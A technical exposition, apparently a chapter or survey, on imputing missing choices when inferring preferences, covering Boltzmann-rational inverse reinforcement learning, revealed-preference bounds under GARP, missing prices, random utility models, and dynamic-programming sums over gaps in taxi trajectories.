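The observer can estimate only the product of beta and the reward from Boltzmann choices, so they cannot tell how carefully the worker chose. This does not affect predictions of missing choices on ordinary days, because every way of splitting the product gives the same probabilities. It does matter if the worker chose under different conditions, such as on a rushed day. If beta halves that day, the probability of the café falls from 0.67 to 0.51, but the observer cannot learn from ordinary days how much beta changed.

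Sequences of choices add another ambiguity. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state. Replacing the reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s)

leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. For example, ignoring discounting, an observer could add a bonus of 5 for entering a certain square and a charge of 5 for leaving it. The two cancel on any taxi trip that passes through. But if roadworks trapped traffic in the square during the gap, the altered reward would predict that drivers went there to collect the bonus. Skalse and Abate prove that Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy behaviour determine the reward well enough to rank all policies in the environment where the observer recorded it. If actions have different consequences elsewhere, that guarantee disappears. An imputation is therefore safer when the missing choices were made under the same conditions as the recorded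 ones.

The ambiguity is much greater when the observer does not know how rational the agent is. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all of the agent's biases and limitations. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the same policy.

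The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They show that three unhelpful explanations are close to the simplest possible:

- The agent values nothing and follows the observed policy automatically.
- The agent values each action it takes for its own sake and always picks the one with the highest immediate reward.
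- The agent dislikes each action it takes and always picks the one with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation must already contain enough information to generate the policy, and a few extra lines of code turn a policy into one of these three. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of its reward also gives an explanation nearly as simple as the original. Preferring simpler explanations therefore cannot distinguish someone who wants lunch at the café from someone who hates the café but always chooses what they like least.

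These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could make any chosen explanation short. The paper also conjectures that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the three above, because it must specify, for example, how strongly each bias affects each decision.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the agent's entire policy, so all the explanations predict the same behaviour and differ only in the reward. When some choices are missing, explanations that fit the recorded choices equally well can also differ in what they predict for the missing ones.

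In the lunch example, suppose the worker's recorded choices at the junction match the last row of the table. The time-inconsistent worker described above fits this record. So does a Boltzmann-rational worker who does not discount and values doughnuts at 1.5, the café at 1 and noodles at 0.5. Now suppose the missing choices are orders the worker placed an hour in advance and could not change.

| Explanation of the record | Café | Noodles | Doughnuts |
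|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers doughnuts, no discounting | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Prefers the café, time-inconsistent | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

If 40 advance orders are missing, the first explanation adds about 20 doughnut lunches to the record and the second about 13. If an observer then re-estimates the reward under the same explanation, the completed record will support that explanation. This agreement is not evidence that the assumption is right, because the observer used it both to fill in the missing orders and to interpret the record.

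### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the choice

Mindermann and Armstrong still see hope for inferring preferences. People routinely judge what others want and where they act irrationally, and these judgements often agree. People must therefore share beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call these beliefs normative assumptions, and hope that a few of them, combined with enough data, could settle the rest.

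In the lunch example, it would help to assume that the value of a meal does not depend on when the worker orders it. A sample of recorded advance orders could then distinguish between the two explanations, because only the time-inconsistent worker would choose differently in advance.

Rawat and Rust review several other ways to identify a reward. One is to assume that the reward for one "anchor" action, such as doing nothing, is known in every state. This is enough if the discount factor and the consequences of actions are also known. Another is to observe the agent in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different consequences, which can identify the reward up to a constant. Researchers can also start from a known reward and infer beliefs. One study they cite assumes that professional tennis players want to win the game, and uses their serves to estimate how they think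 each type of serve affects their chances. These assumptions need independent support, because a model with a wrong anchor can still fit the recorded choices perfectly.

Evidence can also come from behaviour that does not look like a choice. Jeon and colleagues treat many kinds of feedback as a "reward-rational" choice from a set of options that may be only implicit. For example, someone who switches off a robot has chosen to stop it rather than let it continue. If all these choices reflect the same reward, the observer can combine them with the recorded actions. As with any menu of options, a mistake about the implicit ones could make the inference worse.

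An observer who can still contact the agent can ask for new choices. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot first learns from unguided demonstrations, then requests others focused on the features that remain unclear. The method assumes one reward for both sets but gives each its own beta values. In the second set, beta is high for the features the person was told to consider and low for the others. The researchers assign these values, so interpreting the new demonstrations still depends on a judgement about what the person was attending to.

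### Agents who are still learning, and groups without an expert

Two papers from May 2026 relax the assumption that the agent already knows how to get what it wants. Both have implications for imputation, though neither deals with missing choices.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who watches an agent act while it is still learning which actions are rewarding. They first assume only that the agent is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that its average loss compared with the best fixed policy shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then learn which action is best, but is not guaranteed in general to learn how the agent values the others. For example, an agent that always picks the same action might value only that action, or it might value all actions equally.

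Assuming a bound on a learner's total loss limits how many mistakes we can impute, but not when they occur. Suppose the total loss over 10,000 lunches is at most 100, and each lunch away from the café adds at least 1 to that loss. Then the learner ate elsewhere at most 100 times. If the first 100 lunches are missing from the record, all the lunches elsewhere could fall in that gap.

The second model assumes that the agent follows the Boltzmann formula using its current estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates converge on the true rewards. The observer can then recover the relative values of all the actions from how often the agent chose each one, if beta is known and the agent has tried every action. The probabilities used to fill in a missing choice should reflect what the agent believed at the time. A newcomer with no opinion about the three lunch places would choose each with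 probability 1/3, while an experienced worker would choose the café with probability 0.67. Using 0.67 to fill an early gap would assume knowledge that the newcomer did not yet have.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies groups in which nobody behaves optimally. The observer sets an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible reward, and the method keeps only the reward functions that satisfy all the limits. Adding people can shrink this set but never enlarge it. If the limits are correct and the group's behaviour covers enough situations, the remaining reward functions can come close to those that make the true best policy optimal, even if no individual comes close to following that policy.

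The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated person knew about only one. They measured how far the true best policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward. As the group grew from 1 person to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method tends to assign high reward to whatever people do often, including mistakes they share.

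To fill a gap in someone's observed choices correctly, the observer needs to know about that person's limitations as well as the reward the group shares. Suppose part of one person's route is missing near a shortcut they did not know about. The reward learned from the whole group favours the shortcut, but that person would have gone the long way round. A better estimate of the reward therefore does not necessarily give better imputations.

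The method's limits also apply to a person's behaviour as a whole. In the lunch example, an average shortfall of 0.42 would allow noodles on 42% of days or doughnuts on 21%. The worker must choose the café on at least 58% of days, but could choose any meal on a given day. The Boltzmann worker with a beta of 1 has the same shortfall, but the limit allows many other patterns too. Gaps make the method harder to apply because it requires the frequency of each person's actions. A cautious observer would keep every reward that satisfies the limits under at least one way of filling the gaps, which leaves a larger set of possible rewards.

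### Grounds for choosing

The rationality assumption matters least when the missing choices closely resemble many recorded ones. If the menu, the timing and the agent's information were the same, and the gaps are ignorable, the recorded frequencies give the probabilities of the missing choices, so any model that fits those frequencies will produce similar imputations. The observer should therefore first check how the circumstances of the missing choices differ from those of the recorded ones.

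When they do differ, Boltzmann rationality is a sensible starting point, because it allows for mistakes and uses the frequency of inferior choices as evidence. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that it still yields a reward with the correct optimal policies under many departures from the assumed behaviour. Maximum causal entropy is less tolerant, and exact optimality tolerates no departures. This is only partly reassuring for imputation, which also needs accurate probabilities for suboptimal choices.

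The sequential form suits records in which actions open up further choices, as long as the observer does not count near-duplicates as separate options. Exact optimality is best kept for agents known to compute the best option, such as route-planning software. Modeling a particular bias requires independent evidence that the agent has it, and enough variation in the record to measure it. For example, estimating time inconsistency requires choices made at different delays.

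If none of these conditions holds, consistency alone may be the most defensible assumption, even though it leaves several possibilities open. An observer who needs probabilities can instead fill the gaps under each plausible assumption and compare the results, because a wrong assumption can distort the inferred reward as well as the imputed choices. In the lunch example, the observer would report about 20 missing doughnut orders under one explanation and 13 under the other.

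## Bound a missing choice with revealed preference

Consistency can rule out many possible values of a missing choice, but it doesn't give probabilities for those that remain. The remaining range does not depend on beta, a formula for mistakes or a particular utility function. Its width depends on the rest of the record and on how much of the choice or its menu is missing.

### From comparisons to a range

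A basket the shopper buys is directly revealed preferred to any other they could have afforded. Preference can also be revealed indirectly, through a chain of such comparisons. If the shopper passed up basket B to buy A, and on another day passed up C to buy B, then A is indirectly revealed preferred to C. GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, forbids such a chain from leading back to its start if any step is strict. Direct comparisons catch every violation when there are two goods, but chains matter a great deal once there are three, as *Demand Analysis with Partially Observed Prices* (Crawford and Polisson, 2016) points out.

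By Afriat's theorem, any record that satisfies GARP also fits a concave utility function, so assuming concavity in addition to GARP does not narrow the range for a missing choice.

In 1982 the economist Hal Varian used these ideas to predict choices at new prices, and the same method works for a missing choice when the observer knows the prices and the income. A basket is possible only if adding it to the record leaves the record consistent with GARP. Economists call the set of possible baskets the support set. It is convex, so any mixture of two possible baskets is also possible. With two goods the set is an unbroken interval, so the observer only has to find its ends.

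Suppose a shopper chose (5, 5), meaning five units of each of two goods, at prices (1, 1). The choice at prices (2, 1) with an income of 15 is missing. If the shopper spent the whole income and bought q units of the first good, the basket was (q, 15 − 2q), where q is between 0 and 7.5.

At the missing day's prices, (5, 5) costs exactly 15, so whatever the shopper chose is revealed preferred to (5, 5). By GARP, the missing basket cannot have cost less than (5, 5) at the old prices:

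q + (15 − 2q) ≥ 10, so q ≤ 5.

The first good has become relatively more expensive and the shopper can still afford the old basket, so a consistent shopper would not switch towards that good.

Now add a second record, in which the shopper chose (4, 4) at prices (4, 1), spending 20. On the missing day (4, 4) would have cost only 12, so the missing basket is strictly revealed preferred to it. The missing basket must therefore have been out of reach when the shopper bought (4, 4):

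4q + (15 − 2q) > 20, so q > 2.5.

Two recorded choices have cut the range to a third of its original width. Some records would not have narrowed it, such as a choice of (20, 20) at prices (1, 1), because the shopper could prefer that basket to anything on the missing day's budget.

These limits assume that the shopper never wastes money. Economists relax this assumption with Afriat's efficiency level e, under which a basket counts as passed up only if it would have cost at most e times what the shopper spent. The largest e at which a record satisfies GARP is its Afriat efficiency index, so an index of 0.95 corresponds to wasting 5% of the budget. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (Crawford and Pless, 2026) applies Afriat's idea to supermarket purchases.

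| Record and assumption | Possible amounts of the first good |
|---|---|
| Budget only | 0 to 7.5 |
| With (5, 5) at prices (1, 1) | 0 to 5 |
| With (4, 4) at prices (4, 1) as well | Above 2.5, up to 5 |
| Both records, allowing 5% waste | Above 2, up to 7.5 |

Allowing 5% waste reduces the lower limit slightly but removes the upper one, because (5, 5) was only just affordable on the missing day. Even 1% would remove the upper limit. An observer should therefore check how much slack each comparison has before relying on the limit it produces.

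Later calculations can use the range directly. For example, the shopper's average purchase of the first good over the three days is above 3.83 and at most 4.67. The consistency assumption doesn't make the midpoint of the missing amount's range, 3.75, more likely than any other value in that range, so it doesn't justify using the midpoint to get a single average.

### Missing prices

Supermarket records often show a price only when the shopper bought the item. Crawford and Polisson describe a British shopper who bought 2,901 different products over 207 days. Prices are missing for 98.4% of the 600,507 combinations of product and day, so the observer knows what this shopper chose but hardly anything about the alternatives.

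Crawford and Polisson ask whether any set of missing prices would make the record consistent. For each good the shopper did not buy, they look for a "support price", at which a shopper free to buy the good would have chosen none. This works whether the good was too expensive or out of stock, so the observer does not need to know which. In Afriat's inequalities, however, the unknown price is multiplied by the unknown number λ^t, which makes them hard to solve. Crawford and Polisson replace each product λ^t p^t with a single unknown ρ^t:

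u^s ≤ u^t + ρ^t · (x^s − x^t),

where ρ^t_k = λ^t p^t_k for every good k that the shopper bought at time t. The problem is then linear again, and a computer can solve it quickly.

Some records fail this test whatever the missing prices were. In one example, a shopper buys (5, 2, 0) when the first two prices are 5 and 4, and (2, 5, 0) when both are 4. Neither basket contains the third good, so its price doesn't affect what either one costs. At the first set of prices, the chosen basket costs 33 and the other costs 30. At the second set, both cost 28. Each basket is therefore revealed preferred to the other, the first strictly.

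Another of their examples has four missing prices out of fifteen. On one trip the shopper bought one unit each of goods 1 and 3, at prices of 5 and 1, and the price of good 2 is missing. On another trip the shopper bought one unit of good 2 at a price of 2 and four units of good 3 at 4 each, and the price of good 1 is missing. If the observer fills in 2 for good 2 and 5 for good 1, each basket was affordable when the shopper bought the other, and the record fails GARP. Raising the missing price of good 2 above 2 removes the violation, as does raising the missing price of good 1 to 14, even though the shopper never paid more than 5 for good 1 in the rest of the record.

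The main weakness of the approach is that an observer can always suppose, as in that last repair, that an unbought good was prohibitively expensive. Then the only baskets the shopper can be said to have turned down are those made up entirely of goods the shopper also bought that day. If the price of a good is never recorded, and the shopper bought a different amount of it each time, there may be nothing left to test. A high enough price for that good makes every comparison depend on which basket contains more of it, and such comparisons can never form a cycle. Varian proved a result of this kind in 1988.

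*When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* (Auer, 2026) shows how lenient the test can be. It examines the breakfast cereal purchases of 2,282 American households and treats the prices of unbought cereals as free unknowns. All but seven households passed GARP. This is weak evidence that they were rational, because a typical household bought only two different cereals in each period of about three months, which left few comparisons. No imputed prices can make a failing household satisfy GARP, but a household that passes may do so only at implausible prices.

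Further assumptions make the test stricter. When Auer also assumed that an extra dollar was worth the same to a household in every period, the pass rate fell from 99.7% to 92.6%. It fell to 52.4% when she required prices to reflect 23 measured characteristics of the cereals, such as sugar content and brand. But much of that drop came from recorded prices that did not fit the characteristics, so it is not evidence that half of the households chose inconsistently.

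Crawford and Pless take the opposite approach and fill in ordinary prices. In their data on 1,664 Danish households, 98% of prices are missing. They replace each missing price with a random draw from the recorded prices of the same item, calculate the household's Afriat efficiency index, and average the results over 1,000 repetitions. The mean index was 0.51, which would mean that households wasted about half their budgets. Two earlier studies that combined purchases into monthly totals found averages of 0.97 and 0.99. Crawford and Pless attribute most of the difference to having more observations per household, about 129 shopping days compared with around 25 months, because more observations give more chances to detect a violation.

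The imputed prices may also explain some of the violations. If people tend to buy an item when it is cheap, the recorded prices are lower on average than the missing ones, so the missing data are not ignorable. Drawing from recorded prices then makes unbought baskets look more affordable than they were and creates false violations. Repeating the draw 1,000 times does not help, because every draw comes from the same distribution. Auer's free prices err in the other direction because they can take any value. A sensible compromise would be to cap each missing price at a multiple of the highest recorded one and report how the results change with the cap.

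A standard demand model can go wrong even when the prices are correct, because a good's price roughly equals the value of one more unit only for people who buy some of it. For people who buy none, the price is just an upper limit on that value. Crawford and Polisson therefore object to filling in missing prices and then estimating demand as if nothing had been missing. They also show that filling in consistent prices always gives a support set no larger than the one obtained by treating the prices as unknown. This apparent gain in precision is real only if the filled-in prices are correct.

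### Choices recorded only in part

Sometimes the record narrows a choice to a few options. A card statement, for example, shows which restaurant someone visited but not what they ate. Hu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Coarse Revealed Preference*, represent such an observation as a pair (A, B), where A is the menu and B is the part containing the choice. No option in A but outside B can be the best on that menu.

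If the person is never indifferent, the record is consistent with a single ranking exactly when it passes a test called Coarse SARP. The test requires every group of observations to have at least one available option that no observation in the group rules out. It also gives a quick way to build the ranking. The observer puts the options that no observation rules out at the top, sets aside every observation whose menu includes one of them, and repeats with the rest. This takes no more rounds than there are options or observations, whichever is fewer.

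Suppose one restaurant serves soup and steak and another serves salad and pasta. On Monday, all four dishes were available and a diner went to the first restaurant. On Tuesday, the soup had run out and the diner went to the second. Tuesday's visit shows that the diner prefers at least one of salad and pasta to steak. Both were also available on Monday, so the diner cannot have chosen steak that day and must have had soup. Tuesday's dish could still be either salad or pasta. In a longer record, the observer can find the possible values of a missing choice by adding each candidate in turn and repeating the revealed-preference test.

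Operations researchers deal with a similar gap in decisions that consist of several numbers, such as the output of each generator in a power system. Their method, inverse optimization, starts from a "forward" problem that the decision-maker is assumed to have solved. The review by Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, defines the inverse-feasible set as all parameter values θ that would make the recorded decision optimal. For a problem of minimizing θ · x subject to linear constraints Ax ≥ b, a decision x is optimal under θ if it satisfies the constraints and there are multipliers λ ≥ 0 such that

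Aᵀλ = θ and (Ax − b) · λ = 0.

Under the second condition, a constraint can have a positive multiplier only if it binds. When part of x is missing, the observer can treat the missing components as additional unknowns. *Revealing Decision Conservativeness Through Inverse Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) formulates a "partially constrained inverse problem" for these cases.

For instance, suppose an operator must supply at least 10 units of power as cheaply as possible from two generators with capacities of 6 and 8, both of which cost money to run. The record shows that the first generator produced 6 units, but the second generator's output is missing. The second must have produced 4, because any more would have added cost. The operator ran the first at full capacity, so its power costs no more per unit than the second's. If there were a third generator with a capacity of 8, the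 remaining 4 units could have come from the second, the third, or both, so the first generator's output would no longer be enough to determine the others.

*Efficient Learning of Decision-Making Models* (2022) reports a more realistic test with decision-makers who differed in how much risk they would accept. Although the method used only some of their decisions, the parameters it recovered led to the same decisions as the true parameters. For some decision-makers, the recovered parameters differed from the true values, which matters for measuring their attitude to risk but not for filling in their missing decisions. The paper cautions that the method will not always work this well with partial decisions. Missing components enlarge the set of possible parameters, and researchers still lack general conditions under which partial decisions are enough.

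### When no value is possible

With standard rational choice, an observer who finds a ranking that explains the recorded choices can apply it to the missing ones, so each missing choice always has at least one possible value. *Bounded Rationality and Limited Datasets* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2012) proves that this does not hold for several theories in which people simplify their choices. Incomplete records are normal for such theories, since even ten options make 1,013 menus of two or more.

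One of these theories is limited attention. A person picks their favourite among the options they notice, and removing an option they had ignored does not change what they notice. Consider a record with six choices among options a to e:

| Menu | Choice |
|---|---|
| a, d | d |
| d, e | e |
| a, b, c | c |
| a, c, d | a |
| b, c, d | b |
| b, d, e | d |

The person chose a from {a, c, d} but d from {a, d}. Removing c changed the choice, so the person must have noticed c and preferred a to it. By the same reasoning, the choices from {b, d, e} and {d, e} show that the person prefers d to b.

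Now suppose the choice from {b, c} is missing. The person chose c from {a, b, c} despite preferring a, so they must have overlooked a. Removing a would not change their choice, so they must choose c from {b, c}. But they also chose b from {b, c, d} despite preferring d, so they must have overlooked d. By the same argument, they must choose b from {b, c}.

No choice from the missing menu fits the theory, even though the theory explains all six recorded choices. The theory would have passed in earlier studies, which applied such theories only to recorded menus. An observer using a theory of bounded rationality should therefore check that every missing menu has at least one choice that the theory allows. If a menu has none, the observer has to reject the theory or question the record, because any imputed choice would contradict the theory used to impute it.

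### Shares of unrecorded options

The same reasoning can bound how many people chose an option that was never recorded. The random utility model assumes that each person has a fixed ranking of the options and that rankings vary across the population, but it does not require the Boltzmann formula. For example, the city discussed earlier, which counts bus and train passengers but not walkers or drivers, might have data from three neighbourhoods.

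| Neighbourhood | Options | Bus | Train | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Walk, drive, bus, train | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Car-free | Walk, bus, train | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Outlying | Drive, bus, train | 25% | 35% | 40% |

If the observer doesn't assume people are rational, the share of walkers in the mixed neighbourhood could be anything from 0 to 50%. If people are rational, adding the option to drive cannot make anyone start walking. So if the three neighbourhoods have the same mix of preferences, at most 30% walk in the mixed one, because 30% walk in the car-free one. Likewise, at most 40% drive there, so at least 10% walk. If people who like driving avoid the car-free neighbourhood, the comparison is invalid and so are these limits.

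With more options and menus, the calculation needs a computer. Kono and colleagues draw a network whose points are the possible sets of options. Each path starts from the empty set and adds options from worst to best, so it represents one ranking, and the flow along it is the share of people with that ranking. The recorded choices fix the flow on some links. Linear programming then finds the smallest and largest shares that the missing choice could have, given those fixed flows. Combining walking and driving into one "outside option" would leave only the range from 0 to 50%.

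They tested the method on an experiment in which 141 people chose six times from every menu that can be formed from five lotteries. They hid the choice frequencies of two lotteries and tried to bound one of them. The random-utility bounds were much narrower than the simple ones, especially on large menus, but some of the true frequencies fell outside them. The original choices were not quite consistent with any random utility model, so they first fitted a Boltzmann-type model to the visible choices and calculated the bounds from the fitted values. They consider the misses small enough to be acceptable given the extra precision. An observer whose data are really missing could not check how large the misses are, and should widen the bounds if the model fits the recorded choices poorly.

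The problem is harder when the observer does not know what the unrecorded category contains. If the "rest" in the mixed neighbourhood also includes cyclists, the lower limit of 10% applies to walkers and cyclists together, and possibly nobody walks. *Random Utility with Aggregation* (Liao, Saito and Sandroni, 2026) studies categories whose contents vary between people and menus. In its breakfast cereal example, the outside option might be omelettes for some people and pancakes for others. A premium cereal may appear mainly in rich areas, which also have better alternatives to cereal. A menu with more cereals can then come with a different outside option, so even the rule that adding an option cannot raise another option's share may fail.

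In their simulations, an analyst who ignored this and treated the category as a single option sometimes got estimates so biased that they reversed the true ranking of two recorded products. Liao and colleagues identify two conditions, either of which makes aggregation safe. One is that nobody ranks an outside option between two options in the category. The other is that the contents of the category do not vary with the rest of the menu. The city could therefore combine two kinds of bicycle more safely than bicycles and cars.

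### Whether more choices settle the preference

As the record grows, the range for a missing choice can shrink towards a single value, but this is not guaranteed. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, study an observer who sees more and more choices between pairs of options. They prove that every preference consistent with the growing record converges to the same one under three main conditions:

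- The options in the record eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible option, and the observer eventually sees a choice between every pair of them.
- The possible preferences are "locally strict": if x is at least as good as y, there are options very close to x and y for which the preference is strict. This excludes broad regions of indifference.
- The set of possible preferences is closed, meaning that a sequence of them cannot converge to a preference outside the set.

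Recovery can fail without the last condition. Suppose the options are numbers from 0 to 1, the person always prefers the larger number, and the record never includes 0. A rival explanation is that the person likes 0 as much as 1, and that value falls steeply from 0 to a low point at some tiny number, then rises. This explanation fits every recorded choice as long as the low point is below every option in the record. If smaller numbers are added to the record, an explanation with a low point closer to 0 still fits. So however long the record grows, some rival explanation fits it and predicts that the person would choose 0 over 0.9. Assuming from the start that more is better would exclude all of these explanations.

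The theorem also has a version for people who make mistakes. The observer picks the preference that contradicts the fewest recorded choices. This estimate converges to the true preference if the pairs are random draws from the whole range of options, ties almost never occur, and the person is more likely to choose the better option than the worse one. The observer does not need to know how often mistakes happen. For sets of preferences that are not too complex, the number of choices needed is at most proportional to

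ln(1/δ) / r²,

where δ is the acceptable chance of a poor estimate. The number r measures how much more often the person's choices agree with the true preference than with the closest rival that the observer wants to exclude. If a rival differs only on rare choices, r is small, and halving it quadruples the number of choices.

Random gaps only slow this process down. Gaps that remove a whole region of options can stop it, because no recorded choice then distinguishes between preferences in that region. Gaps that depend on which option was chosen can reverse the estimated ranking. If someone chooses B 60 times out of 100 but only half of those choices are recorded, the observer sees 30 choices of B and 40 of A, and concludes that the person prefers A.

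An observer who knows a person's preference can fill in a missing choice between two options, but may also want to know the utility function behind it. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) show in *Recovering utility* that the utility function can be harder to recover. Even when a preference has essentially only one utility function of a given type, a sequence of functions of that type can fit ever larger records of choices without approaching the right one. For gambles with money prizes, they solve this by assuming that people prefer a gamble that pays more in every circumstance. In the models they cover, recovering the preference then also recovers the utility function and, where the model includes them, the person's beliefs about how likely each circumstance is.

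## Sum over every path that could fill a gap

If an observer's rationality assumption gives probabilities, the observer can do more than rule out values. The observed-data likelihood sums over every way of completing the record. This sum usually has far too many terms to list, but for many records the observer can calculate it exactly without listing them.

### Maximum-entropy IRL in formulas

Maximum-entropy IRL gives each whole trajectory a weight that grows exponentially with its total reward. In the notation of Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the probability of a trajectory τ is

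P(τ) = q(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z.

The total reward R(τ) is usually θ · φ(τ), where φ(τ) adds up the trajectory's features, such as its left turns and travelling time, and θ holds the weights the observer wants to learn. The factor q(τ) is the probability of everything the agent does not control, which is the starting state and the results of its actions. Z is the sum of q(τ) exp(R(τ)) over all feasible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two routes across a city differ in total reward by 1, the better one is e (about 2.7) times as likely.

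On a road network, where each turn always has the same result, this model is equivalent to maximum causal entropy without discounting. The two differ when actions have random results, because the formula above then gives extra weight to lucky outcomes, as if the agent could partly control them.

For a complete trajectory, the slope of the log-likelihood is the trajectory's features minus the average features that the model predicts. If part of the trajectory is missing, the slope becomes

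(average φ over all completions of the record) − (average φ over all trajectories).

The observer adjusts θ until the two averages agree. Each average covers many trajectories. For example, with 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 action sequences.

According to *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016), the first applications of the model calculated Z exactly by dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by reusing the solutions to shorter ones. The same technique can sum over every path that could fill a gap.

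### Gaps of known length

Suppose a taxi's log notes every ten minutes whether the driver is at the airport, in the centre or in the suburbs. Under the current guess at the reward, the driver moves between them with these probabilities:

| From | To airport | To centre | To suburbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Centre | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Suburbs | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The log shows the driver at the airport at 12:00 and in the suburbs at 12:30, but the entries for 12:10 and 12:20 are missing. Nine paths could fill the gap.

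Let α_t(s) be the total probability of all paths that start at the last recorded state and are in state s after t steps. Any such path was in some state one step earlier, so

α_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_s α_t(s) P(s′ | s).

Let β_t(s) be the total probability of getting from s at step t to the next recorded state at the right time. By the same reasoning,

β_t(s) = Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s) β_{t+1}(s′).

The forward calculation starts with α = 1 at the airport, and the backward one with β = 1 in the suburbs. Multiplying α and β for a given district and time gives the total probability of all completions that pass through that district at that time.

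| Time | District | Forward, α | Backward, β | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:10 | Airport | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.43 |
| 12:10 | Centre | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.104 | 0.45 |
| 12:10 | Suburbs | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.028 | 0.12 |
| 12:20 | Airport | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.034 | 0.15 |
| 12:20 | Centre | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.138 | 0.59 |
| 12:20 | Suburbs | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.26 |

For each time, the products add up to 0.232, which is the gap's contribution to the likelihood. The last column gives the probability of each missing entry. Based on the 12:00 entry alone, the airport is the driver's most likely location at 12:10, but the 12:30 entry makes the centre slightly more likely.

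Hard imputation would do badly here. The two most likely completions are airport then centre, and centre twice. Each has a probability of 0.06, so whichever one the observer kept would account for only 26% of the total.

The observer can also use the recursion to draw completions at random with the correct probabilities. The observer first draws the 12:20 entry from the last column. If it is the centre, the observer then draws the airport, the centre or the suburbs for the 12:10 entry, with probabilities proportional to 0.5 × 0.4, 0.4 × 0.5 and 0.1 × 0.6.

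The amount of computation grows linearly with the length of the gap instead of exponentially. On a map of 100 places with 4 actions at each, a forward pass over 10 steps takes at most 4,000 multiplications. This works because the next move depends only on the current state, so all paths that meet in a state can share the rest of the calculation. If a driver avoids streets already used that day, the state has to include those streets, and the number of states may become too large to handle.

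Snoswell and colleagues found that published algorithms for maximum-entropy IRL only approximated these sums when actions had random results. Their exact version learned rewards more accurately and handled a large set of real driving data.

To include noisy readings in the same calculation, Suresh and Doshi multiply each term by the probability of the observer's reading given the true state and action. Suppose a phone mast reading places the taxi in the centre at 12:10, and the mast gives that reading 80% of the time when the taxi is there, 10% when it is at the airport and 30% when it is in the suburbs. The probability that the taxi was in the centre then rises from 0.45 to 0.82.

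### Gaps of unknown length

A GPS trace may show where a taxi reappeared but not how many road segments it crossed in between. The observer could run the recursion for every possible length and add the results, but Mai and colleagues obtain the total directly by solving a system of linear equations. Let u be the last state before the gap, and let x(s) be the total weight of all paths from u to s, whatever their length. Such a path either has length zero, which requires s = u, or arrives from another state s′. Therefore

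x(s) = (1 if s = u, otherwise 0) + Σ_{s′} P(s | s′) x(s′).

Suppose the taxi disappears at junction u and reappears at junction v. From u, the driver goes to v with probability 0.6, to another junction w with probability 0.3, and otherwise straight to the destination. From w, the driver goes to v with probability 0.5, back to u with probability 0.2, and otherwise to the destination. From v, the driver always goes to the destination. The equations are

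x(u) = 1 + 0.2 x(w)

x(w) = 0.3 x(u)

x(v) = 0.6 x(u) + 0.5 x(w),

and they give x(v) = 0.80. The direct move contributes 0.60 and the route through w contributes 0.15. The remaining 0.05 comes from the infinitely many routes that loop back through u first. The paper also gives a version for a single gap that fixes x(u) at 1. That version leaves out the loops and would give 0.75.

If several trips have the same destination, the equations for their gaps differ only in where the 1 appears. A computer can therefore do most of the calculation once and reuse the result, so the number of systems to solve does not depend on the number of gaps.

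A similar system supplies the probabilities P(s′ | s) themselves. On a road network, let z(s) be the total weight of all paths from s to the destination. Then z is 1 at the destination, and elsewhere

z(s) = Σ_{s′} exp(r(s, s′)) z(s′), with P(s′ | s) = exp(r(s, s′)) z(s′) / z(s).

A path can loop, so this sum may be infinite. Mai and colleagues prove that the equations have a unique solution if the weights of the moves out of each state add up to less than 1. To meet this condition at a junction with four equally good exits, each exit must have a reward below −ln 4, or about −1.39. On complete taxi data, solving the equations took 1.50 seconds, while the usual method of repeated updating took 96.1 seconds and gave nearly the same reward.

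Mai and colleagues describe x(v) as the probability of reaching v, but this is correct only if the agent cannot return to v. Suppose every path from u leads to v, where the driver circles the block and comes back with probability one half. Then

x(v) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2,

which cannot be a probability. It is the expected number of visits to v. Dividing it by the total weight of all paths from v to itself, which is also 2 here, gives the correct arrival probability of 1.

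Neither number accounts for how the gap arose. If the receiver misses each reading independently with probability d, the observer should multiply a path's weight by d for every reading missed along it, which reduces the weight of long detours. If d is 1/2, the probability that the next reading after u comes from v is 2/3. These distinctions probably matter little for the taxis, because all four learned weights are negative and make loops unlikely.

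### How much the sum improves the reward

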